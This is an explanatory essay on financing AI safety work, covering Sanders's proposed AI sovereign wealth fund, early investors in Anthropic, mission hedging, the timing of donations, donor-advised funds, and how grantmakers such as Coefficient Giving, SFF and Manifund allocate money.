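Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of the largest AI companies, which they would pay in shares to a public investment fund. The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

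A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission could block company decisions that harm Americans, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Companies that also have other large businesses would have to separate them from their AI business, so that the public's stake is in the AI business.

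Half of Anthropic at its listing value and half of OpenAI at a valuation of $850 billion would together be worth about $1.2 trillion. Most of the $7 trillion that Sanders expects must therefore come from other companies, and the total depends heavily on how much of their value the law would assign to AI.

The fund would pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for each American. Few fast-growing AI companies pay large dividends, so the fund would probably have to sell shares. Every year it would need to raise five times the $68 billion of stock in Anthropic's listing. It could sell fewer shares at first by starting with smaller cheques.

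Sanders argues that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge and creative work, so the public deserves a share of what it earns. *Democratising AI* similarly presents profit-sharing as a way to recognise the human work behind training data. Sanders also points to more than 100 existing sovereign wealth funds, including those of Norway and Alaska. Those two were built on oil revenue, and oil fields can't be moved abroad the way engineers and computers can.

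Critics told The Center Square that the tax would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive work abroad. A company that left after the tax would still have lost half its stock, so companies are most likely to leave while Congress debates the bill. Investors might also hesitate to back new AI companies if they feared that the "one-time" tax would be repeated. Opponents would almost certainly challenge the law in court, because the US Constitution restricts federal taxes on property.

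His office also claims that if AI valuations fall, the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. The government wouldn't have paid for the shares, so it would lose no money it had spent. But the fund's shares would fall as much as the private owners' shares, and anyone who had come to rely on the yearly payment would lose too.

The bill could do more for AI safety through the voting power it grants than through the money it raises. A half-owner could delay a dangerous model, which no grantmaker can do. Sanders has said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down." However, the commission would have the same financial conflict of interest as the OpenAI Foundation's board, and voters with a cheque at stake might object to a delay. A president who opposes regulation could also nominate commissioners who would never use their power to delay models.

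Sanders's office lists health care, education and housing among the uses for the money, but sets nothing aside for safety research. The tax might even reduce funding for that research. If it applied equally to charitable holdings, the OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 13% of the company, and the Anthropic founders' pledge would fall from $112 billion to $56 billion at the listing value. Donors who support both the bill and private giving for AI safety should want an exemption for shares already pledged to charity.

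### A levy that pays for safety

A small levy on revenue, reserved by law for safety work, would work better than any of these proposals. Other American industries already pay for their own oversight. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the review of their medicines, and nuclear operators cover most of their regulator's budget.

A 1% levy on Anthropic's revenue in the year to September would have raised $350 million, about three fifths of what donors in Manifund's table gave to AI safety in 2025. Revenue is much harder to hide than profit, and the levy would start raising money in its first year. It also wouldn't change who owns the companies, so it wouldn't reduce the shares that founders and employees have promised to charity.

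A flat-rate levy on AI companies' sales would need a law, and legislators could later divert the money to something more popular. A cautious developer would also pay as much as a reckless one with the same sales. An agency that depends on a few companies' payments might become reluctant to restrict them, because its budget would fall with their revenue. Legislators could reduce this problem by fixing the agency's budget in advance and adjusting the rate each year to cover it.

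## Investing in AI companies and the timing of gifts

Some donors to AI safety work bought shares in AI companies years before those shares were worth much. An early investor gets to know the founders and may influence them, and if the company succeeds, the profit can pay for grants. AI shares should also be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work may need money most. Critics say these investments helped build the systems the donors fear.

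Anyone who holds such shares must also decide when to sell them and give the money away. That decision now depends heavily on what other donors do, because thousands of Anthropic employees may start giving at about the same time.

### Three early investors in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn made his first fortune from Skype and decided around 2008 that advanced AI could threaten humanity's future. He later co-founded the Future of Life Institute and a centre in Cambridge that studies existential risk. He also bought a stake in DeepMind before Google acquired it. According to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, he told an Estonian newspaper that he invests in AI companies simply to be present and talk to the people who run them.

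In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) puts the company's value in that round at $623 million. He invested again in 2022, and Forbes estimates that he put in about $60 million in total. His exact holding isn't public, and he told Äripäev's reporters that several later rounds had diluted it considerably. Forbes now estimates that he holds 1.15% of Anthropic, a stake worth $15.6 billion at the listing price, or about 260 times what he paid. People familiar with the investment told CNBC that he hadn't thought it would be profitable, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*.

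Tallinn has given away far less than that so far. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes many of his grants, gave $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024. He says those figures leave out about half of his giving, so his total for 2024 was perhaps $80 million, or half a percent of what his Anthropic shares are now worth. He says he hasn't given more partly because shares in private companies are hard to sell. His Anthropic shares are still under a lock-up. If he sold a tenth of them at the listing price, he would raise nearly as much as Manifund expects all AI safety donors to give in 2026.

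Anthropic's share price may fall before Tallinn can sell. Bourgi reports in *Elon Musk didn’t sell a single share in SpaceX’s record $85.7B IPO* that the stock rose 17% on its first day, lost nearly 16% over the next three sessions, and was just below its $83 listing price by 26 November. Based on Forbes's estimate of his holding, Tallinn gained and lost about $2.7 billion within a week, well over four times what donors gave the whole field in 2025.

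Dustin Moskovitz also took part in the 2021 round. He and Cari Tuna own no part of OpenAI, although their foundation gave $30 million to its nonprofit in 2017. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake, which Forbes estimated at $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle. According to Forbes, Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest."

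If the $500 million estimate was based on the March 2025 price of $5.61 a share, the stake was worth about $7.4 billion at listing. If it was based on a later, higher price, the stake contained fewer shares and was worth less. The transfer doesn't completely remove the conflict, because the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

The third investor was FTX, which paid $500 million for non-voting shares in the 2022 round. After FTX collapsed, the people winding it up had to raise cash for its creditors. In March 2024 they arranged to sell two thirds of the stake to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. An Abu Dhabi investment company took more than half of those shares, and the trading firm Jane Street paid $100 million for its part. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic’s $81 Billion IPO Is the Biggest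 Ever* reports that the whole stake sold for about $1.3 billion and calculates that the shares would have been worth roughly $37 billion at the listing price.

FTX sold its Anthropic shares for more than two and a half times what it paid, but still missed most of the gain. The sale was right for the creditors, who couldn't reasonably wait for a stock market listing that might never happen. A donor who plans to hold AI shares for years needs to have no large debts.

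### Whether the investments sped up the race

A new AI company needs money to hire researchers and rent computing power. Once it has a good model, its rivals have a reason to release theirs sooner. So an investor who fears a race between AI companies but funds another competitor may do more harm with the investment than he can undo with the profits.

Tallinn takes this criticism seriously. He told The Wall Street Journal that it was great to have a company so focused on safety, but that funding it also spread the technology. He has also written that the criticism is fair if one considers what all similar donors should do, not only his own investment. His main reply is that well-known AI founders can easily raise money. He thinks that if he and Moskovitz had refused, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic just as quickly, perhaps at a higher price.

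He is probably right that Anthropic would have raised the same money anyway. Other companies founded by people from OpenAI have raised large sums from ordinary investors, and Anthropic raised $580 million only a year after its first round. But if so, that weakens one of the reasons for investing, because the donors didn't do much to get a safety-focused company started. The clearest benefit is that the profit now belongs to someone who will spend it on AI safety, rather than to a venture capitalist who would have passed it on to pension funds and university endowments.

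Tallinn guesses that the founders wanted investors like him so that venture capitalists' demand for profit wouldn't shape their early strategy. If so, his investment may have given Anthropic more freedom at the start. That counts in favour of the investment if Anthropic has been more careful than it would have been with venture capitalists' backing, and against it if the investment mainly made a dangerous race look respectable.

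Other investors could replace Tallinn's money more easily than his reputation. An engineer who worries about AI might take a job at Anthropic after seeing that he had invested, whereas she would learn little from a venture capital firm's investment. Tallinn accepts that his investment may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. The computer scientist Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest partly because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans. He also worried that owning the shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. One critic suggested that donors who invest despite serious doubts should publish those doubts first, so that prospective employees can read them. That seems a good idea and would take the donor very little effort.

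The objection is much weaker for someone buying shares now. When a donor buys Anthropic stock on the Nasdaq, the money goes to whoever sold it. Her purchase might push the price up a little, which helps a company that pays its staff in shares, but one donor's effect on a company worth well over $1 trillion is tiny.

For the same reason, she can't do much by threatening to sell. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* describes several mission-driven investors who hold Anthropic shares because they hope to help the company keep its commitments. All of them saw a risk of "impact washing", in which their reputation hides a company's failure to live up to its values, and each was prepared to leave if that happened. But another investor would buy their shares, and a special share gives the founders a majority of the votes on most matters, so these investors' money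 gives them little power over the company. They may still persuade people at Anthropic, and a public exit would embarrass the company.

### Mission hedging

Another reason Tallinn gives for his policy is that he expects the world to need his donations more if AI progresses quickly, which is also when his shares will be worth most. Economists call this mission hedging, which means holding assets that gain value when a donor's money is most needed.

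The economist Brigitte Roth Tran developed the idea for charitable endowments. She showed that a foundation trying to limit the damage from a polluting industry might do better to buy more shares in polluters than to sell its holdings on principle. Its investments would then gain value if the industry grew and did more damage, and lose value if the industry shrank and the foundation needed less money. Hauke Hillebrandt, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, extended the strategy to other causes, including AI.

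In a simple example of the hedge, a donor thinks AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. Each dollar she puts into AI shares becomes $4 if AI advances fast and 50 cents if it advances slowly. She could instead buy a safe asset that turns each dollar into $2.25 either way. Both investments turn a dollar into $2.25 on average, so an ordinary investor who dislikes risk would choose the safe asset.

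The donor also cares about how much good a dollar does when she gives it away. Suppose it does 3 units of good in the fast world, because the dangers are greater, and 1 unit in the slow world. For each dollar she invested, her AI shares do 4 × 3 = 12 units of good in the fast world and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the slow one, an average of 6.25. The safe asset does 2.25 × 3 = 6.75 units in the fast world and 2.25 in the slow one, an average of 4.5. The AI shares do almost 40% more good with the same average return, because more of their return comes in the fast world, where each dollar does more good.

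The result reverses if other donors also made their money from AI. In the fast world they would all be rich at once, so the best projects would already have funding and an extra dollar might do only 0.5 units of good. The table compares the scores.

| Good done by a dollar in the fast world | In the slow world | Score for AI shares | Score for the other asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6.25 | 4.5 |
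| 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.69 |

When the two investments have the same average return, the donor only has to ask whether a dollar will do more good if AI advances quickly than if it advances slowly. This depends on how fast the dangers grow compared with other people's giving. If a dollar does the same amount of good either way, the two investments are equally good.

Suppose that all other safety donors hold AI shares, and that the good an extra dollar does halves each time their giving doubles. Their giving multiplies by 4 in the fast world and halves in the slow one, so it is eight times as large in the fast world. The need for safety work would have to be more than eight times as great there for mission hedging to do more good than the safe asset. If the need is only three times as great, the AI shares score 2 and the safe asset scores about 3.1.

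The real field is less extreme. Moskovitz and Tuna, its largest donors, got most of their fortune from Facebook, so their giving doesn't rise and fall exactly with Anthropic's share price. But the value of the employees' pledges, the founders' pledge, the company's fund and Tallinn's stake does. Mission hedging was a good reason for Tallinn to own such shares in 2021, when hardly anyone else who cared about AI safety did. It is a much weaker reason for an Anthropic engineer to own them in 2026. If AI companies disappoint investors, a donor who sold early and bought something else could keep good research groups running.

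Mission hedging also fails if the money arrives too late. Tallinn has said that his policy of investing in start-ups and giving away the proceeds doesn't work well if the most dangerous systems are very close, because he can't sell his shares in time. In the original example, the AI shares do better than the safe asset only if the donor can sell and usefully spend at least 71% of their value in time in the fast world. Anthropic's listing should make selling easier once the lock-up ends, but choosing good grants also takes time.

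Donors also risk owning the wrong company. If AI advanced quickly but Anthropic lost to a competitor, the danger would rise while the donor's shares fell. A serious accident could also push the shares down if it led governments to restrict AI companies, just as AI safety work needed emergency funding. A donor who wants to hedge against fast progress should therefore spread her money across AI developers, chip makers and data centre companies. Most Anthropic employees have nearly all their wealth in the company's stock because they work there, and few would choose that portfolio as a hedge.

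### Giving before the Anthropic money arrives

In early December 2025, Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio wrote that donations would be worth more before the expected flood of Anthropic money arrived, Transformer reported. He usually gives away half of his income, and he was considering giving some of his savings as well.

His example uses a charity that expects $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A supporter has $200,000 to give. If she gives it all now, the charity has $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If she splits it evenly, the charity has $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Her second $100,000 raises the charity's budget by 9% if she gives it this year, but by only 1% if she gives it next year. Early money can also help a charity hire and train people, so that it can spend the later money well. Kaufman wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours, a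 careers advice charity, before Open Philanthropy started funding it.

The same reasoning applies to the whole field. If total spending on AI safety rises from $500 million a year to $2 billion, and the good done by an extra dollar falls in proportion, that dollar does a quarter as much good as before. A donor who waits and earns 30% on her savings has $1.30 to give, which does about a third as much good as $1 would have done at the start, so she should have given it then.

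Each of these assumptions is open to challenge, and most plausible changes make the advantage smaller.

| Assumption | Good done by giving $1 now, compared with saving it |
|---|---|
| Spending rises from $500 million to $2 billion; savings grow 30% | 3.1 times |
| Spending rises only to $1 billion | 1.5 times |
| The value of a dollar falls with the square root of spending, so it halves when spending quadruples | 1.5 times |
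| There is an even chance that the new money never arrives | 1.2 times |
| Savings grow 220%, as Anthropic shares did between February 2026 and the listing | 1.2 times |
| The donor's favourite group gets none of the new money | 0.8 times |

People who replied to Kaufman doubted that the money would arrive. Forecasters at the time thought Anthropic would most likely go public around June 2027, and one commenter gave a 50% chance that it never would. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so the pessimists were wrong about that. They may still be right that employees will give less than people hope, or will be too busy to give soon.

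Kaufman's argument depends more on how quickly the new AI donors give than on how rich they are. Nan Ransohoff estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. She also expects the new AI fortunes to add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If a twentieth of that yearly sum went to AI safety, the field would receive an extra $1.85 billion a year and easily pass $2 billion. If the new donors gave away only 1 to 1.5% of the $370 billion each year, as rich Americans did in earlier booms, a twentieth would be less than $300 million a year, and giving now would be at most about 20% better than waiting.

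Another reply was that large funders can also anticipate the new money. They can spend more of their own now and less later, until an extra dollar does about as much good in one year as in the next. Coefficient Giving seems to be doing something like this. Semafor reported that it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, and Coefficient expects about half of that to go to AI and biological risks. A small donor who gives early therefore has less of an advantage than the simple calculation suggests, though Coefficient can't fund everything.

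Kaufman's argument also depends on which group a donor wants to support. According to Transformer, PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, and MIRI are unlikely to receive much money from sales of Anthropic stock. If their budgets don't grow, a dollar will be just as useful to them next year, and a donor who earns 30% in the meantime can give them more. But a small group may need the money now to pay its staff, so a donor should check that the group can wait.

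The case for giving early is weakest for Anthropic employees. An employee who sold shares in the spring 2026 tender offer at $25.91 and gave the cash away missed a gain of 220% by the time of the listing. If spending rose fourfold, as in the simple model, giving in the spring would still have been about a quarter better than waiting, but if it only doubled, giving then would have been worse. She couldn't have known the share gain or the rise in spending in advance, which is a reason to divide gifts between years and reduce the risk of giving everything at a bad time.

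A year after Kaufman's post, there is still time to act on his advice, because few Anthropic employees can make large gifts before the lock-up ends. A modest grant made before then that lets a research group hire a manager or train new staff could be worth much more than the same grant in 2028, even if the threefold estimate is too high.

### How long money stays in donor-advised funds

Even after an employee has given her shares away, a research group may wait years to receive anything, because many of the gifts will go into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for paying out. *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* (Allardice and Goldberg, 2026) reports that these funds hold more than $300 billion in the United States and pay out around a quarter of their assets a year. A substantial part of those payouts goes to other donor-advised funds.

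Nick Allardice runs GiveDirectly, and David Goldberg founded Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. Both organisations would benefit if donors gave faster, so they have an interest in making the delay look bad. Paying out a quarter a year is five times the minimum for private foundations. But this is an average, and Allardice and Goldberg are most worried about the accounts far below it, whose owners took the tax deduction years ago and have granted nothing since.

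If an account pays out a quarter of its balance every year and its investments don't grow, half of the money is gone after about two and a half years, and about 24% is left after five. If a fifth of the payments go to other donor-advised funds, about a third of the money still hasn't reached the charities that do the work after five years. An account holding AI shares could empty even more slowly. If the shares gain 30% a year and the donor grants a quarter of the balance, the account shrinks by only 2.5% over the year.

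Moskovitz and Tuna have had a similar problem. They want to give away most of their fortune as quickly as they can, but Forbes noted that it keeps growing. The couple gave more than $600 million in 2025, according to *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025). That was roughly 3% of his personal fortune and their foundation's assets, which Forbes put at about $21 billion combined.

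Anthropic and its employees gave away shares worth between $2.7 billion and $4 billion in 2026. If all of the shares went into donor-advised funds that pay out at the average rate, charities of every kind would get between about $700 million and $1 billion in the first year, and half of the money would still be in the accounts at the start of 2029. A donor who thinks the next few years are the most dangerous could avoid this delay by setting her own deadline for paying out the money, such as three years after she gives the shares.

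Once the shares are in the account, she no longer has a tax reason to keep them. She can ask the account's sponsor to sell enough to fund the next few years of grants. Keeping the rest in AI shares makes sense only if she still thinks they are a good hedge.

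## How grants are chosen and how fast giving can grow

A donor who has sold her shares still has to decide what to fund. Few engineers have time to investigate research groups, so most will rely on someone else's judgement. Current methods of choosing grants differ a lot in how much staff time each grant takes, and staff time limits how quickly the field can use new money.

### Investigators at Coefficient Giving

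At Coefficient Giving, one investigator is mainly responsible for each grant. Some grants start with an application, and others renew funding for a group that has done well. Increasingly, the staff decide that an organisation should exist and look for someone to found it. The investigator talks to the people involved, studies the plan and the budget, suggests changes and writes a recommendation. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant then needs approval from only one other person.

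The changes a funder suggests to a proposal can matter more than the final decision. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025) describes a researcher, Jason Gross, who asked for $10,000 of computing power for one experiment. After several conversations, Gross and a colleague received $1 million to try something much bigger. They then founded Theorem, a company that works on proving mathematically that software does what it should. Mendel was trying to recruit colleagues, so he naturally chose a success, but a funder who only said yes or no would have paid for the $10,000 experiment at most.

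The grants have also become much larger. In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to technical safety, security and building up the field, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute.

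### Advisers and pooled funds

Longview Philanthropy advises many donors. Its staff investigate projects and recommend grants, and donors can either make the decision themselves or pay into a pooled fund and let the staff choose. Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and the running total on its website rose by another $177 million in the first half of 2026, according to Manifund. Coefficient Giving does similar work for donors other than Good Ventures. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million from them that year, across all its causes.

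In a conversation for Asterisk with Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich explained why such funds suit technology donors. In his experience, these donors want to be effective, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. Paying into a shared fund lets them rely on its staff instead of hiring their own. The disadvantage is that the fund has to justify its choices to all of its donors, so it will tend to avoid politically awkward or very speculative projects.

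### Regranting and public listings

Applicants describe their projects publicly on Manifund's website and state the smallest sum they could use. Anyone can ask questions and offer money. Some offers come from regrantors like those at the FTX Future Fund. Once the offers reach the minimum, Manifund checks that the project is legal and charitable, then sends the money.

Regranting makes use of people who would never take a grantmaking job. A critic of Coefficient who commented on Mendel's post had sent the organisation the names of about ten possible grantmakers. Many didn't want to give up their research but were interested in regranting alongside it.

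Small grants can't distribute large sums, however. The $1 million round by grantmaking.ai funded 33 projects, at an average of about $30,000 each. At that size, spending $1 billion would take about 33,000 grants. Regranting and public listings are best at finding unknown people early, before they need sums that only larger funders have.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Tallinn uses, plans to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. It recruits temporary recommenders. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes been one, wrote in a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that recommenders have been in the community for a while and investigate for a month or two. An algorithm called the S-process then combines their judgements.

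For each project, a recommender draws a curve that shows how much good she thinks the next dollar would do at each level of funding. The curves fall because a group pays for its most important work first. The algorithm hands out the money in small amounts, each to the project where the next dollar has the highest estimated value.

Suppose a recommender has $350,000 to direct and is considering two groups, one that tests AI models and one that works on policy. She values the first dollar to the testing group at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls evenly to zero at $500,000. She values the first dollar to the policy group at 6, and the value of each further dollar falls evenly to zero at $600,000.

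| Money given out so far | Testing group has | Value of its next dollar | Policy group has | Value of its next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 10 | $0 | 6 |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | 6 | $0 | 6 |
| $350,000 | $250,000 | 5 | $100,000 | 5 |

The testing group gets the first $200,000, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 6. After that, the policy group gets $2 for every $1 that goes to the testing group, because the policy group's curve falls half as steeply. When the money runs out, another dollar would do equal good at either group, so the recommender couldn't improve the result by moving money between them.

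A second recommender now joins with her own $350,000. She thinks the testing group is useless and the policy group excellent. The two recommenders take turns, and each can see what the projects have already received. The second gives everything to the policy group. The first then sees less need there and puts all her money into the testing group, so each group ends up with $350,000. A committee that had to agree might have given the testing group nothing. The S-process deliberately favours projects that excite at least one recommender. This is a good way to find unusual ideas, but it can also fund a project that the other recommenders have good reasons to reject.

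The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders to determine how much money each one directs, and the funders make the final decisions. Each curve is a guess by someone with limited time, so it is less exact than it looks. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient's AI teams, wrote in reply to Alexander that he knew of specific information against some of SFF's recent grantees. Another commenter sensibly suggested that Coefficient share such information with SFF.

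### Ransohoff's estimate of the new money

How much money these methods will have to allocate depends on how much AI donors give. The best-known estimate, from Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), is $37 billion to $100 billion a year of new giving to all causes. She started from three pools of wealth, and the table compares her figures for them with their values at Anthropic's listing price.

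| Pool | Ransohoff's calculation, May 2026 | Her value | Value at the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850bn | $220bn | $180bn to $220bn |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a $900bn company | $90bn | $112bn |
| Anthropic's employees | An older estimate of $20bn to $40bn, adjusted for the company's higher value | $60bn | $66bn |
| Total | | $370bn | $358bn to $398bn |

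Her total has held up well, partly by luck. The founders owned less of Anthropic than she assumed, but the company was worth two thirds more. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which didn't exist in May, would add another $71 billion.

To get a yearly figure, Ransohoff assumed that donors would want to spend 10% of their assets a year. She considered this conservative, because foundations pay out 5 to 9% on average and donor-advised funds 20 to 25%. For her higher figure, she assumed that both companies double in value and that worried donors spend 15%. That comes to $111 billion, which she rounded down to $100 billion.

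The 10% annual payout rate is much less certain than the $370 billion total. The averages Ransohoff cites describe money already in charitable accounts, whereas the founders still own their shares. The OpenAI Foundation makes up about 60% of her total, and it is approving grants at less than 1% of its stake a year. If it paid out 1% and everyone else 10%, new giving would be about $17 billion a year. If all three pools paid out only the 1 to 1.5% that rich Americans gave in earlier booms, it would be $4 billion to $6 billion. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, also doubts Ransohoff's numbers because of the record of the Giving Pledge, billionaires' promise to give away most of their wealth.

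Berger thought 10% was "not a crazy assumption", though he stressed that the possible range was very wide. Reich could imagine the estimate being too low. People who expect AI to bring abundance within 10 or 20 years should want to spend their money before then, because afterwards there may be fewer causes that need it. Ransohoff's figures were for intended spending, and she thought actual spending could be much lower.

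If funders gave as much per employee as Coefficient and the Gates Foundation do, giving away $37 billion a year would take between about 3,300 and 8,200 people, and $100 billion would take up to 22,000. Coefficient has about 180 employees and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, or $11 million per employee. The Gates Foundation gives about $9 billion a year with one or two thousand employees.

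### How many grantmakers AI safety would need

Coefficient's technical AI safety team granted $140 million in a year with three investigators. People often note that, at that rate, granting $10 billion a year for AI safety alone would take more than 200 investigators, and the whole field has only 30 to 60.

The $140 million and the three investigators both come from Mendel's post. The $140 million was his forecast, made near the end of 2025, of the team's total for that year, up from $40 million in 2024. The team tripled in size during 2025, so it averaged fewer than three investigators, and dividing by three understates the amount per person. But generalist colleagues often handled the non-technical side of large grants, and leaving them out overstates it. About $47 million per investigator is a reasonable estimate for that team, but it may not apply elsewhere.

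The estimate of 30 to 60 is less well supported. The Counterfactual, a newsletter about AI safety, repeats it as fact, but it comes from a guess that a former Coefficient grantmaker made in 20 minutes in March 2026. He guessed 70 to 90 if programme leaders and advisers were included.

The number of grantmakers needed depends heavily on how much each can give away. In the table, $10 billion is a little over a quarter of Ransohoff's lower estimate, and $1.85 billion is a twentieth of it.

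| Given per grantmaker each year | Basis | Needed for $1.85bn a year | Needed for $10bn a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13m | Manifund's total for 2025, divided among 45 grantmakers | about 150 | about 800 |
| $30m | Coefficient's lower estimate for a new hire's first year | about 60 | about 330 |
| $47m | Coefficient's technical team in 2025 | about 40 | about 210 |
| $100m | Coefficient's higher estimate for a new hire | about 20 | 100 |

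The two estimates for a new hire come from *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, so they may be generous. $10 billion is far more than AI safety is likely to receive soon, so the smaller sum is a more useful guide. It would add to the roughly $1.85 billion that Manifund already expects for 2026. At the technical team's rate, the field would need about 80 grantmakers to handle both, 20 to 50 more than it has. That is far fewer than 200, but Coefficient has struggled to hire even three or four technical grantmakers at a time.

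### Whether grantmakers are the real shortage

Alexander's experience at SFF left him puzzled by Coefficient's appeal for staff. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, including the AI testing groups METR and Apollo and the training programme MATS. If temporary recommenders could find such grants, he didn't see why Coefficient needed more people to make them.

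Muehlhauser declined to discuss those five, but gave four reasons why good groups can still lack money. Some want to depend less on Coefficient. Others could use more money, but not as well as Coefficient's other grantees could. A group may also have grown since its last grant, or be waiting for an investigator to become free. Only the last two reasons are about staff time. Another investigator at Coefficient wouldn't help a group that wants other funders, but a new donor would. So someone with $50 million could probably find good uses for it in AI safety fairly quickly, without building a staff, by starting with groups that experienced funders already support.

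Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, also doubted the shortage. He estimated that the field had about 1,400 workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If organisations average ten staff, each grantmaker looks after about three of them, which didn't seem like much to him. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that it is better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them, because much of her team's work is to bring those people in. Abramovitch was unconvinced, and thought that if money is plentiful and projects are scarce, some grantmakers should run projects instead.

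His ratio is good evidence that the existing groups don't need many more people to review them. It is weaker evidence about new organisations, because Muehlhauser says that identifying gaps and finding founders takes far more staff time per dollar. Most of any very large increase would also have to go to new organisations, since $10 billion a year divided among 1,400 workers would be about $7 million each.

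### Ways to give more with limited staff

One obvious remedy is to train more grantmakers. The Counterfactual proposes an introductory course and fellowship places, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* presents the work as a career. Muehlhauser wrote that four people his team hired during or soon after university had moved large sums within 18 months. A commenter pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford, so ordinary graduates might not do as well. Coefficient also needs experienced managers to supervise beginners, which limits how many it can take on. For technical roles it wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most such people would rather do research. When Mendel received his offer, he was the only candidate still under consideration.

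Larger grants to proven groups help sooner. Two Coefficient grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and another two recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Either grant provides more money than hundreds of small ones and takes a fraction of the work. But large renewals strengthen groups that the main funder already likes and make mistakes more expensive. One commenter cited Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI as a reason for caution. Funders seem willing to accept more of this risk. Julian Hazell, who used to work at Coefficient, thinks grant investigations across the field are less rigorous than they were a year earlier.

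Someone else could do part of the investigators' work. In 2026 Manifund ran an essay prize on what systems might manage the coming money, with results announced in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*. One winner argued that people look for problems their own tools can solve. Venture capitalists look for start-ups and researchers look for research projects, so problems that need both go unsolved. He proposed "field strategists", who would work out what is missing and plan projects for others to carry out. *What’s wrong with grantmaking* develops the idea, arguing that applicants currently have to diagnose the field's needs, design a project and offer to run it themselves. If strategists did the first two jobs, reviewers would only have to judge whether an applicant could carry out the plan.

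This would make applications quicker to judge, but good strategists need much the same knowledge as good grantmakers, who are already scarce. The prize's judge also wasn't sure that one person can execute a strategy devised by another.

With prizes, funders can skip most of the checking in advance because they pay only for success. In 2004 one team won $10 million for flying a privately built crewed spacecraft to space twice within two weeks. The 26 competing teams had together spent more than $100 million. The Counterfactual suggests billion-dollar prizes for key technical problems in AI safety. Success is hard to define, though, because a dangerous AI system might pass every test the judges can think of. Prizes would work better for narrower tasks, such as finding a flaw in a published safety method. Prizes also favour teams that can afford to work unpaid until they win.

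A funder can also promise to buy a product before anyone has made it. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease that met agreed standards, and by 2020 the programme had reached more than 150 million children. Ransohoff helped set up a similar scheme for removing carbon dioxide from the air. In AI safety, this approach could pay for auditing tools or secure computing centres, because a buyer can specify those in advance, but it suits early alignment research poorly because nobody yet knows what the product should be.

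AI systems can already help reviewers summarise applications, check budgets and find earlier work on the same idea. But applicants can also use them to write more proposals, and the judge of Manifund's prize published only the "non-slop" entries. AI review adds little when the main question is whether a founder can run an organisation, because investigators often learn this from private conversations. It will probably save the most time on renewals, where a grantee has years of results to examine.

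### Donors' tastes

Some critics think the supposed shortage of good organisations has more to do with the donors than with the organisations. Ransohoff partly agrees. She wrote that American charity, at $600 billion a year, could absorb another $50 billion without much trouble, and that what matters is whether enough projects will appeal to these donors. If not, she expects the money to stay unspent. *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* argues that the money is at least as likely to be spent badly, because donors often pay for weak projects.

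*Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* argues that donors who say a community group can't absorb money often mean that the group can't manage it. As a counterexample, the essay describes a Vermont housing trust that started with $200,000 from the city of Burlington and now holds 3,000 affordable properties. It contrasts the trust with Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million plan for schools in Newark, which relied on expensive consultants and failed to improve results.

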